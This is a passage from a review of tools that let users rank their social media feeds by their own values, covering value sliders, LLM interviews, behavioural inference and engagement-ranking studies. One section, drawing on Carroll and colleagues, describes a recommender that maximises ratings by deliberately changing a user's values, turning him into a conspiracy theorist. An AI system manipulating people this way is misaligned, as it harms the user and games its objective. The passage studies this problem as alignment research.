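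Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people as they used the extension. Each began with a single framework, without knowing there was a larger library, and then switched to the full library. Ten of the 12 preferred the full library, and some said it let them be more exact or offered names that made more sense to them. Many had arrived with no particular values in mind. One participant saw "obedient" in the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, and realised they wanted to avoid them. Another saw a lot of political content after the first re-ranking, worked out which choices might have caused it, and changed them. So the list helped people form preferences as well as report them. The preference for the full library is weaker evidence because everyone tried it second, after some practice with the sliders.

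The larger experiment had 257 participants, who each used Alexandria on their own X feed for ten minutes. Of these, 44 received the full library and the others each received one of the six frameworks. Participants re-ranked their feeds 6.8 times on average. Those with the full library set a weight for 48.9% of the values, or about 38 per person, though this varied greatly between participants.

Kolluri and colleagues use the term "value displacement" for a drop in the weight people give a value when they have more values to choose from. The mean weight on "Equality" was 0.50 among people who had only the framework containing it, and 0.07 among people who had the full library. The researchers suggest that people with the full library had found narrower values that came closer to what they meant, such as "Care, compassion, empathy" (0.30), "Broadminded" (0.23) and "Tolerance" (0.13). Eighteen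 values had significantly different weights in the two conditions. With the full library, the weights on all but one of them were smaller or indistinguishable from zero. The exception was "Adherence to norms", which people with a single framework mostly ignored and people with the full library lowered.

If the explanation is right, a short list of broad values gives the program misleading information, because users may give "Equality" a high weight only because the list has nothing that fits them better. However, the time limit could also explain the figures. Ten minutes is not long to consider 78 values, and a value's mean weight also falls when fewer people get to it. Different people used the two versions, so nobody can check whether someone who wanted "Equality" moved to "Tolerance" or ran out of time. The groups also started differently, since only those with the full library went through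 the introductory screens.

The choice of values on the first screen may also have affected the results. That screen included "Knowledge, Informativeness", which 88.6% of participants used, more than any other value, and "Collectivism", which was among the values people most often lowered. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the opening values may influence what users go on to explore, so whoever designs the first screen has some power over the value model.

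A library of 78 values still leaves gaps. People who saw only one framework named a missing value in 84 answers, and the full library had a counterpart for 55 of them. The remaining requests included wealth, queerness and cultural values. The experiment compared lists of values, so it didn't measure whether anyone's feed improved. Whether users can recognise a feed ranked by their values is a separate question.

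### Writing an instruction

A text box lets users say what they want in their own words instead of choosing from a list someone else wrote. In Bonsai, the feed builder that El Malki and colleagues made for Bluesky, users describe the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into a draft. The draft suggests accounts, lists and search terms to draw posts from, and includes short prompts under "include posts about" and "limit posts about". Users can edit everything, mark each prompt as strong or mild, and choose how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

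Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of these feeds included an instruction to remove or reduce something, and one participant asked Bonsai to "avoid outrage-farming content". Many other requests had little to do with values, and Alexandria has no sliders for them. Twenty-three feeds specified a format, such as links to research papers, 16 specified kinds of source, and 14 specified a language or place.

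Participants found it easy to start. One, who had used rule-based feed builders a lot, said Bonsai produced in five minutes what would otherwise have taken hours. Four participants then put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile. Five made small changes and stopped once the feed was good enough. The other six found that the first feed fell short, and either stopped using it or built another.

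One of those six had asked for people nearby and for accounts that their contacts followed. Bonsai had no data on where accounts were and couldn't suggest accounts from a user's network, but it accepted the request anyway and returned a feed full of strangers. A text box accepts any instruction, so the user can't tell in advance which ones the program can carry out. A slider offers fewer options, but it corresponds to something the scorer tries to measure.

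Participants found some wishes hard to write down. One wanted fewer posts that recommended software tools but weren't quite advertisements, and never found a definition that covered them. Another tried to describe their sense of humour. A third wanted to see less about a political conflict for their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when the people living through the conflict couldn't avoid it.

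*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compares writing a prompt for a language model with two older ways of building a personal filter, labelling example posts and writing rules. Thirty-seven social media users without technical training each built a filter with all three methods. Prompting was generally faster and produced better filters, mainly because they caught more of the posts that the user was aiming at. But labelling examples took less mental effort, and rules gave people more control and a clearer view of what the filter was doing.

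### Answering a language model's questions

If people struggle to describe what they value, a program can help by asking questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test of this idea in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a topic and the conversation so far, and told it to write the next question. One version asked open questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented examples, such as an article on yoga and mental health, and asked whether the person would read it.

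After up to five minutes, the participant answered new test questions, such as whether they would like to read particular newspaper and magazine articles. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers compared this score with GPT-4's score before it had learned anything about the participant. They also tested two other topics, the rules for a valid email address and when it is acceptable to steal bread.

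Across 388 participants, having a model question users usually worked at least as well as the alternatives. It beat a paragraph written by the user in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed, although many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. For articles, open questions clearly did better than having people label examples. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. Their later answers resembled those of people who had written a paragraph without talking to a model, so the questions do not seem to have pushed them towards particular views.

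Some participants misstated their own rules. One wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted an address ending in .edu. GPT-4 predicted people's answers about email addresses slightly worse with their written instructions than with no information, though Li and colleagues say this could be noise.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to actual feeds three years later, with newer models, in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They argue that people want custom feeds but don't foresee the decisions involved, a problem they call the articulation gap. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour has probably not considered how much sarcasm to allow. Their interviewer, a language model, first asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome. It suggests options and raises cases the user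 hasn't mentioned. Another model uses the resulting written description to filter and rank Bluesky posts.

All 400 participants first described a feed by hand. The researchers then assigned some to be interviewed and others to rewrite their description, with instructions similar to those the interviewer received. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. About 62% of those with a preference therefore favored the new feed, while people who had rewritten their description by hand split almost evenly between their two feeds. This comparison makes the result fairly convincing, since it suggests that the questions themselves helped and that more time and good advice were not enough. Popowski and colleagues found no significant extra mental burden or frustration.

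Still, the interview gave more than a quarter of people a feed they liked less. It helped most when someone's first description had left out their more specific or unusual preferences, so a program might offer the interview mainly to people whose first description is vague.

### Correcting examples

Even a good interview takes place before the user has seen the feed. *Promptimizer* (2025) describes people who start a content filter with a vague idea of what they want and notice the filter's mistakes as they browse. A program could collect their corrections as they notice these mistakes. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) connects this approach with interactive machine teaching, in which the user teaches the system by giving examples, checking what it has learned and correcting it.

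In early 2023, 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter reordered the first ten posts in their feeds to match their preferences and noted what made each post matter. Most considered the author the most important feature, often because they knew the person. Four of the six Instagram users had no posts from close friends or acquaintances among their ten, and one noticed this only during the exercise. A library of values does not capture this kind of preference, because a friend's post about a bus journey may express none of those values.

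One design for a teachable agent came from that exercise. After someone likes or dismisses a post, the post splits on screen into its author, text, pictures, hashtags and topic, and the user taps the part that prompted the reaction. The agent keeps a history of these lessons, and the user can delete any entry. Saved posts serve as further examples. The feed ends after a number of posts set by the user, which gives a natural moment for teaching. The design was a proposal with drawings and had not been built. Some of the 24 participants said they didn't want to teach an agent when they used social media for entertainment, so the design would confine teaching to a separate mode.

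Goyal and colleagues built a similar system on Bluesky. In the second of their two small studies, ten people compared three versions. The simplest had only buttons for reacting to posts, and the next added filters, written requests and a visible list of stored preferences. The fullest also had weights, topics the system inferred and explanations of why each post appeared. Seven participants found that the system had misread why they reacted to a post. Several found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls. With the fullest version, participants tended to react to posts while reading and tidy the list of preferences later.

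Goyal and colleagues call this tidying "preference debt". Each tap takes little effort, but it adds a rule that may no longer match what the user wants or may combine badly with other rules. After 200 taps, Ana could have built a value model she can't understand.

A program can reduce the misreadings by stating what it thinks it has learned. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had people choose between pairs of options, either films or responses to a moral dilemma. Beforehand, a language model had written reasons for choosing many such options and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as a film's emotional depth. After each choice, participants saw a few statements about what the model would infer, for instance that they loved emotional depth or would rather skip it. One version let them keep or delete each statement, and another let them change its strength.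 The program then found the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta - \bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ measures how badly the weights predict the person's choices, the second term keeps the weights small, and $\bar{\theta}$ holds the weights implied by the person's corrections. A larger $\mu$ gives those corrections more influence relative to the choices.

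In two experiments with 450 and 449 people, the ten dimensions improved predictions of choices that the program had not seen. Corrections could improve the predictions further, and consistently made participants more willing to endorse the model's account of them. Neither experiment used a social media feed, but the method suits one well because Ana would only have to reject a wrong sentence about herself, which is much easier than writing the right one.

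### One request in three forms

Whichever method Ana uses, the program has to store her answer in some form. If she says, "less outrage, but keep me informed about politics," the program could turn that into value weights. The table applies three pairs of weights to four invented posts, which are labeled from 0 to 2 as in Alexandria. The first number in each pair is the weight on outrage, and the second is the weight on political information.

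| Post | Outrage | Political information | −1, +1 | −0.5, +1 | −0.6, +0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report on the council's budget | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Furious post with news that tomorrow's vote is now tonight | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Photo of a friend's dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rant that mentions the vote in passing | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |

With equal weights, the urgent news ties with the dog post. Halving the penalty for outrage moves the news above the dog post but brings the rant level with it. The third pair of weights puts everything in a sensible order, though Ana would have to find it by trial and error. It also still scores each post separately, so if a calm account of the rescheduled vote appears, the furious one keeps its score of 0.6 even though she no longer needs it. The weights don't capture what Ana meant by "but keep me informed", which is that she will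 put up with outrage when there is no other way to get the news.

A written profile can preserve that meaning:

> Ana wants to know about political decisions, especially local ones. She dislikes posts designed to make people angry, but she doesn't mind anger in a post that tells her something important she can't learn elsewhere.

A language model can apply the profile to cases that Ana never mentioned, such as a bitter cartoon about the budget. But the profile doesn't fix how much each part matters. The weight given to "important" depends on the scorer, and may change with a different model or an update to the same one. "Especially local ones" is also a guess, which Ana will find only if she reads the profile. And a scorer that gets one post at a time can't take into account what she could learn from other posts, so the program would have to include the other candidates in its input.

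Conditional rules make the decisions explicit:

1. Hide a post if it is angry and contains no political news.
2. If an angry post contains political news, show it below any calmer post on the same event.
3. If the first 20 posts contain fewer than three with political news, add the least angry ones available.

The third rule sets a minimum for the whole feed, which neither weights nor a post-by-post profile can do. Ana can also check whether the program followed the rules. But the first rule hides a friend's angry post about being evicted, which she would certainly want to see, and nothing in her request justifies a minimum of three. Every exception needs another rule, and as rules are added, they begin to conflict.

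Participants in Goyal and colleagues' first study used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree, though one avoided filters almost entirely for fear of missing something. This division suits Ana's case, where a reasonable value model might keep the profile as the main record, add a rule for the minimum amount of news, and use weights only to order the rest.

### Whether an obedient feed is a good one

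A program could follow Ana's instructions perfectly and still give her a bad feed. She may have forgotten something, or asked for something she'll tire of within a week. One Bonsai user tried to recreate the feed of accounts they followed, found that the posts they engaged with most came from those accounts, and went back to the original feed. Kolluri and colleagues worry about a values-based filter bubble, in which people give more weight only to values that fit their ideology and see less of anything else.

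This objection is strongest when users state their values once and the program never revisits them. Popowski and colleagues designed their interview to uncover what people have forgotten, and users can make corrections if they change their minds after seeing the result. Several Bonsai users also wanted sources they would never otherwise have come across, rather than more of the same, and some were delighted with what they got.

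The evidence supports this reply only up to a point. Li and colleagues checked their predictions against what people said minutes later about articles those people had not read. Popowski and colleagues asked people which of two feeds they preferred. Both results suggest that better questions bring a program closer to what people want when they look at actual posts. That is probably closer to their considered preferences than their first attempt to describe what they want. Neither experiment could show whether people would still endorse the feed after three months, or would know more about the politics they had asked to follow.

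If the program adds variety or opposing views that Ana never requested, the operator, rather than Ana, has to decide how much to add. The program can avoid most of this problem by asking her, "You've seen no posts from the other side of this debate for a month. Do you want some?", though this gives her one more question to answer.

### Who will do the work

Most people may never answer questions about what they value, judging by how few use Bluesky's custom feeds or the controls that platforms already provide. Several of the 24 people who rearranged their feeds had once made lists of accounts on Twitter or Mastodon and given up, usually because the lists took too much effort to set up and keep current.

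The experiments don't show how many people would use better tools, because their participants were paid volunteers. Bonsai's participants received $50 each and were active Bluesky users, a group likely to be unusually interested in custom feeds. Even so, only four of the 15 put serious effort into their feeds. One participant, who was very happy with the results, said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control."

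Easier ways to state values would help. Answering an interviewer's questions takes less work than filling an empty text box, and deleting wrong sentences from a draft takes even less. People could also adopt values that others have written. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a marketplace in which communities propose values and others subscribe to them, so that one enthusiast's work serves thousands. El Malki and colleagues suggest combining stated goals with preferences inferred from behaviour, which several of their participants requested. This would save the most effort, but it would bring back the behavioural data that many people wanted to escape. One Bonsai user had been glad to like and reply to posts again without worrying about how this would affect the feed.

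Such controls can still be valuable to the few people who use them, as screen readers are. But low use weakens any claim that intermediaries will change social media as a whole. El Malki and colleagues also see a risk of "user agency theatre", in which a company offers controls that few people use, cites them as proof that users are in charge, and keeps ranking everyone else's feed by engagement.

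## Inferring values from behaviour, and the limits of doing so

Behaviour can fill in what Ana leaves out when she describes her values. She didn't think to mention old maps when she set up her program, but she opens every old map of her town that appears. Few people keep a written profile up to date, while clicks, likes and follows accumulate without extra work. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that platforms get far fewer survey answers than reactions, which makes the answers harder to predict. Behaviour provides most of the available evidence about Ana, but a builder who uses it has to decide which of her actions reflect something she values.

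### One set of clicks, several explanations

Suppose Ana's feed contains 100 posts written to provoke outrage, and she opens 80 of them. She may enjoy outrage, or she may dislike it but be unable to resist the posts. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a program cannot tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right, however much behaviour it observes.

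They describe a person with two components. The reward function, $R$, assigns a value to each action in each situation, so it represents what the person wants. The planner, $p$, turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases, habits and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Now reverse both components. Let $-R$ be the reward function with every value's sign changed, and let $-p$ be a planner that treats any reward function the way $p$ would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel out:

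$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Someone who pursues what she wants therefore behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wants who consistently acts against them. Both explanations predict 80 openings for Ana and will make identical predictions about her next 100 posts. Several other combinations of wants and ways of acting on them also fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts | What a program would do |
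|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys outrage | Opening a post is worth +1 | Takes the better option 80% of the time | Show more |
| She can't resist it | Opening a post is worth −1 | Takes the worse option 80% of the time | Show less |
| She has a habit | Nothing either way | Opens 80% regardless of what she wants | Draw no conclusion |
| She wants whatever she does | +1 for the exact choices she made | Always takes the best option | Show more posts like the 80 |

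The last row is close to what a platform recommender assumes when it treats each reaction as a sign that the user wants more.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so the second row is about as simple as the first. The last two rows are simpler still, because a short program can construct them from the record of what Ana did. A realistic account would have to specify how strongly each bias affects her and when, which takes a much longer program.

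If a builder assumes that people usually act on their wishes, they can rule out the implausible reading that Ana acts against hers in everything she does. But a person who usually acts sensibly can still have a few weaknesses, so this assumption doesn't settle whether Ana values outrage content or has a weakness for it. The identification problem is therefore worst for the kind of content that makes people want an intermediary.

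People routinely judge each other's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" (beliefs about which wants are likely and which behaviour is sensible) that they cannot have learned from observation alone. A program needs such assumptions too, and its builder has to supply them.

### Trusting the user's answer

The obvious assumption to add is that Ana's own answer determines which explanation the program accepts. If she says she would rather see fewer outrage posts, the program rejects the first explanation and treats her 80 openings as a sign of how hard she finds such posts to resist. It can still learn from her behaviour about subjects she hasn't mentioned, such as old maps.

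This assumption has a drawback, because people's accounts of themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions. In another experiment, researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants then contradicted what they had said before. People also tend to overlook their own biases. Ana might say she dislikes outrage because that sounds better.

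If what users say they value always overrides what they do, the model can't use their behaviour to correct a mistake in what they said. Someone who says local news is important and then skips every article would get a feed full of local news they don't read.

A builder could instead infer Ana's values from what she does in her better moments. Saving an article for the weekend probably reflects her values more closely than tapping on an argument at midnight. But choosing which moments count as better is another normative assumption, because her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

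### Why a longer visit can mean a worse feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when a well-meaning platform ignores this problem. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If it had contained salad, refilling it would have been fine.

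In their model, each user has an impulsive "system 1" and a thoughtful "system 2". Kleinberg and colleagues count only system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which is their normative assumption. While Ana scrolls, each post gives system 2 an average value $v$ and costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each post, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, the remaining posts are worth nothing to her, but she may not be able to stop. Each post appeals to system 1 with probability $m$, which the researchers call moreishness, and she then goes straight on to the next one. The expected length of her visit, $T$, and its expected value to her, $S$, are

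$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{m}{1-m} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{mW}{1-m}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit she wanted and the second covers the part she didn't. If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table uses invented numbers, with $v = 3$ and $W = 1$.

| Feed | $q$ | $m$ | Posts per visit | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
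| Posts interest her for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Posts are more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Posts are even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| One step further | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both make Ana's visits about twice as long, but one doubles their value to her and the other almost halves it. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish between them. If it keeps choosing increasingly moreish posts, her visits get longer until she suddenly stops using the app, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

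Giving someone else control of the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because the platform in this model already wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point about a browser plug-in that re-ranks posts according to the user's activity. Without further information, the plug-in would also have to favour posts that increase engagement. An intermediary that learns only from clicks could therefore repeat the platform's mistake, which the user installed it to avoid.

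But moreishness isn't always harmful. If quality rises along with it, a moderately moreish feed can serve Ana best. Beyond some point, engagement keeps rising while the value to her falls, and the platform cannot tell where that point is.

The model also suggests that Ana's return after a break is a better sign of value than the time she spends scrolling, because System 2 decides whether to open the app. This depends on her correctly predicting what a visit will be worth, as the model assumes. People who regularly open an app and regret it may not predict this so well.

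### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preference diverge on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a paid-task website. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

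Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions its author expressed, and what they felt while reading it. For political tweets, they also judged the political leaning, whether the author was hostile to opponents, and whether the tweet changed how they felt about each side. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the newest-first timeline varied.

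| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
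| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose, so the behaviour it used reflected some of what they wanted. But they preferred political tweets from the newest-first timeline to those the ranking chose. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, which a company could easily have taken as proof that they liked everything about it.

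The researchers then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranking, and was less partisan and less hostile.

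But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostile tweets became less common mainly because the timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's. So asking people what they want to see can make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

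Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by engagement showed users more posts from people of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. A preference for one's own political side may therefore be more deliberate than other kinds of group preference. Ranking by stated preference would not correct it, because it is part of what people say they want.

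The small pool of tweets may also explain part of the result. Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of them, and participants might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been any. The researchers also tried using hostility to break ties between tweets that a participant rated equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side, so a small addition to the ranking rule can avoid the problem, at least in a pool this size.

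The simulation was exploratory, and it used participants' real answers about every tweet. An intermediary would have to predict most of those answers, so its feed would match people's wishes less closely. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Likes, replies and follows

A builder can treat different kinds of reaction differently. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared several kinds of action with people's stated values. In autumn 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and measured each person's values using the 19 in Schwartz's theory, which include tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts.

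For each person, the researchers compared the order of the 19 values in the person's own answers with their order in a set of posts. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Posts or actions | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |
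| Posts that X's ranking tended to promote | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average score of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. X's ranking tended to pick the ones that matched less well.

People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and replies still count for more than likes in X's current weights. If Ana replies to a post to argue with it, the ranking may show her more posts she objects to.

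Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has tested this explanation causally. The data on people's own reactions are also thin, covering 961 reactions by 149 people, of which only 6.8% were replies. A second, preregistered study again found that the ranking conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.199), but found a very slight match for Republicans (0.037).

These results favour a value model that learns from follows, reposts and likes, without automatically counting replies as approval. Even so, a score of 0.4 leaves a lot unexplained. It also concerns broad values, so a single repost is weak evidence about any particular post. Follows also partly reflect the platform's earlier rankings because, as Milli and colleagues note, people tend to follow accounts the ranking has already shown them.

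### When the feed changes the user

Ana's values will also change. She may have a child and lose interest in nightlife, or read enough about planning to start caring about drains. If the program never updates its value model, it will keep ranking content by values she no longer holds. If it updates the model after every click, it may be learning from changes in her values that it caused.

In the simplest version of this mistake, the program only counts how many posts a user opens. Suppose it shows Ana 10 posts about planning and she opens 5. It concludes that she likes planning and shows her 40, of which she opens 16. The count has more than tripled, but the proportion she opens has fallen from 50% to 40%. The program would infer that her interest has grown, when it has only shown her more planning posts. Comparing proportions instead of counts fixes this.

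It is harder to know what to do when the feed really changes what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate being shown conspiracy posts at −100 at first, and at +100 once they had persuaded him. A system that maximises his ratings over time loses 100 points at the first step, recovers them at the second and comes out ahead from the third onwards. Its best plan is therefore to convert him, even though he would have objected at first.

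Judging everything by Bob's original values would prevent this. But suppose he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his values. If he later changed his mind, the system would try to change it back.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count and find a serious fault in each. The table applies five of them to Ana's feed.

| Whose judgement counts | Rule for Ana's feed | Main fault |
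|---|---|---|
| Ana at each moment | Update after every reaction | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Ana at the start | Keep her first profile | Holds her to values she has outgrown |
| Ana at the end | Ask in a year whether she is satisfied | Rewards any persuasion that leaves her satisfied |
| Ana as she would have been without the program | Estimate how her values would have developed | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
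| Every Ana the program could produce | Act only if all of them would prefer it to doing nothing | May permit nothing at all |

The program from the earlier sections, which orders today's posts by weights Ana has set, is closest to the second row. It doesn't plan for her future reactions, so it has no incentive to change her values, and its main risk is that it keeps them as they were. If its maker trained it to maximise her satisfaction over several months, it would have an incentive to change them.

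Training a recommender to optimise only for the user's next reaction would not fully solve the problem, because it would not discourage clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait wins an immediate click but gradually destroys the user's trust. They say this was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

Before a program can avoid influencing Ana, its builder needs to define influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if her values develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. But doing nothing could mean leaving Ana with X's own ranking, which may also change her, or with a newest-first feed. Either way, nobody can observe how the same person's values would have developed without the program.

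*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes predicting these changes before a recommender is deployed. The method learns how people's preferences respond to different recommendations, defines some changes as safe, and penalises the recommender for causing others. In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty caused changes closer to those defined as safe. However, the designer has to specify how preferences lead to choices (the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument), so the method still depends on the kind of assumption that cannot be inferred from behaviour.

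A program can still update its value model readily when the evidence comes from outside its own ranking, as when Ana searches for an account herself or writes a new instruction. If she becomes more interested in something the program has been promoting, it can ask her, as a precaution, before promoting it further.

### How well language models learn a person's preferences

All of these methods require a model that can build an accurate profile from someone's history and keep it accurate. Researchers have recently produced many tests of this ability. According to *HyperTrace* (2026), existing benchmarks cover recommendation, memory over long conversations, preferences people reveal only indirectly, and profiles that change. *HorizonBench* (2026) focuses on evolving preferences, and *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) examines whether language models keep following a user's preferences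 over long interactions.

*HyperTrace* measures whether the model's responses suit the person, whether the model predicts the person's preferences, and whether its profile matches the person. An intermediary needs an accurate profile as well as accurate predictions. A model could correctly predict that Ana will open 80 out of 100 outrage posts and still wrongly record in her profile that she enjoys them.

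In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) at Woven by Toyota provide a direct comparison with conventional recommenders. They train language model agents to imitate individual users so that companies can test recommenders on them. Each agent has a short description of a person and a record of what that person viewed and rated.

The agents predicted ratings much better than matrix factorisation, an older method that finds patterns in many users' ratings. Their average error on films was 0.42 points, compared with 1.00 for matrix factorisation. The figures were 0.40 and 0.99 for books, and 0.50 and 1.01 for video games.

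In another test, each agent received 20 items and had to identify the ones its human counterpart had interacted with. When half the items were correct, the agents classified 82% of films, 84% of books and 81% of games correctly. A harder version with only two correct items in 20 is more relevant, because a feed contains many more unwanted items. The reported accuracy for films in that version is 71%, but an agent that rejected everything would score 90%. Bougie and colleagues also report that the agents found 43% of the correct films, and that 84% of the films they picked were correct. These figures can't all be right for such lists, because agents that made so few wrong picks would have a much higher accuracy. The results of the harder version therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

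The rating test has limitations too. Matrix factorisation is more than fifteen years old, and the test included none of the rankers that large platforms now use. The language model was probably trained on a great deal of text about well-known films, books and games, whereas Ana's feed consists of posts that nobody has reviewed. The results make it plausible that a language model can learn someone's tastes from a history and a short description. They don't show whether it would detect a change in Ana's tastes, or whether she would agree with its account of them.

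The best evidence on written profiles for feeds is still the interview experiment by Popowski and colleagues, which drew its profiles from what people said. There seems to be no comparable evidence for profiles learned from behaviour on a feed.

### Letting behaviour suggest and the user decide

Platforms already combine stated and inferred preferences in a limited way, by including predicted survey answers in the ranking. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. Rankings still depend mostly on engagement, partly because survey answers are scarce.

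An intermediary could use a few answers from a user to decide how to interpret thousands of clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a sensible host would learn which foods are like chips and which are like salad, then decide how much to infer from what guests eat. Ana's program could ask her about each kind of post: "When you open posts like these, do you usually want more of them?" If she says yes for old maps and no for outrage, the program can use her clicks on maps to refine its value model and ignore her clicks on outrage. This works less well for posts that mix a kind she wants with a kind she doesn't, such as a furious post about the demolition of a historic building.

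A more careful procedure uses behaviour only to propose changes. Suppose that the program notices a pattern that the value model doesn't explain. It writes a sentence describing the pattern, together with the evidence and the likely effect on the feed:

> You opened 14 of the last 16 posts with old maps of your town. Do you want to add "interested in local history maps" to your profile? You would see about two more of these posts a day.

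Ana can accept the change, refuse it, or try it for a month. The value model stays the same until she answers. The program also records a refusal, so that it doesn't repeat the question after the next map. Ana has approved every entry in the resulting profile and can trace each one to a date and a reason.

The same procedure can handle contradictions. If Ana asked for posts about planning but skips 27 out of 30, the program shouldn't quietly remove them. She may find them too long or only want to read the headlines, or the scorer may have confused town planning with wedding planning. Asking her can distinguish these possibilities, which look the same in a record of skipped posts.

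Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the central step by letting people keep or delete statements a program made about them, but no one seems to have published a test of the full procedure on a live feed.

The approach could fail if Ana tired of the questions and accepted every proposed change without reading it. Her behaviour would then control her feed again, but with her formal approval. The program could ask fewer questions by making small changes itself, such as showing more posts in a language she reads, and asking only about changes with larger effects. Its operator would then decide which changes count as small.

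Approval also relies on Ana's stated answers, so it has the weaknesses Armstrong and Mindermann describe. She may answer differently if asked whether she is "interested in political conflict" than if asked whether she "wants more angry posts". And if the program has been promoting a subject for months, she may sincerely approve of an interest it helped create. The proposal can at least include that information: "You have seen four times as many of these posts since March because of your settings." Ana may still say yes, but she'll know the feed played a part.

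## Turning values into a ranking

Ana's program now has posts to rank and a record of what she wants. It can rank the posts by combining value labels with her value weights, or it can give the posts and her written instructions to a language model and ask for a ranked list. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes the first method in enough detail to reproduce it.

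### Schwartz's circle of values

The method uses the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. Schwartz defines values as goals that guide people across many situations and vary in importance from person to person. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

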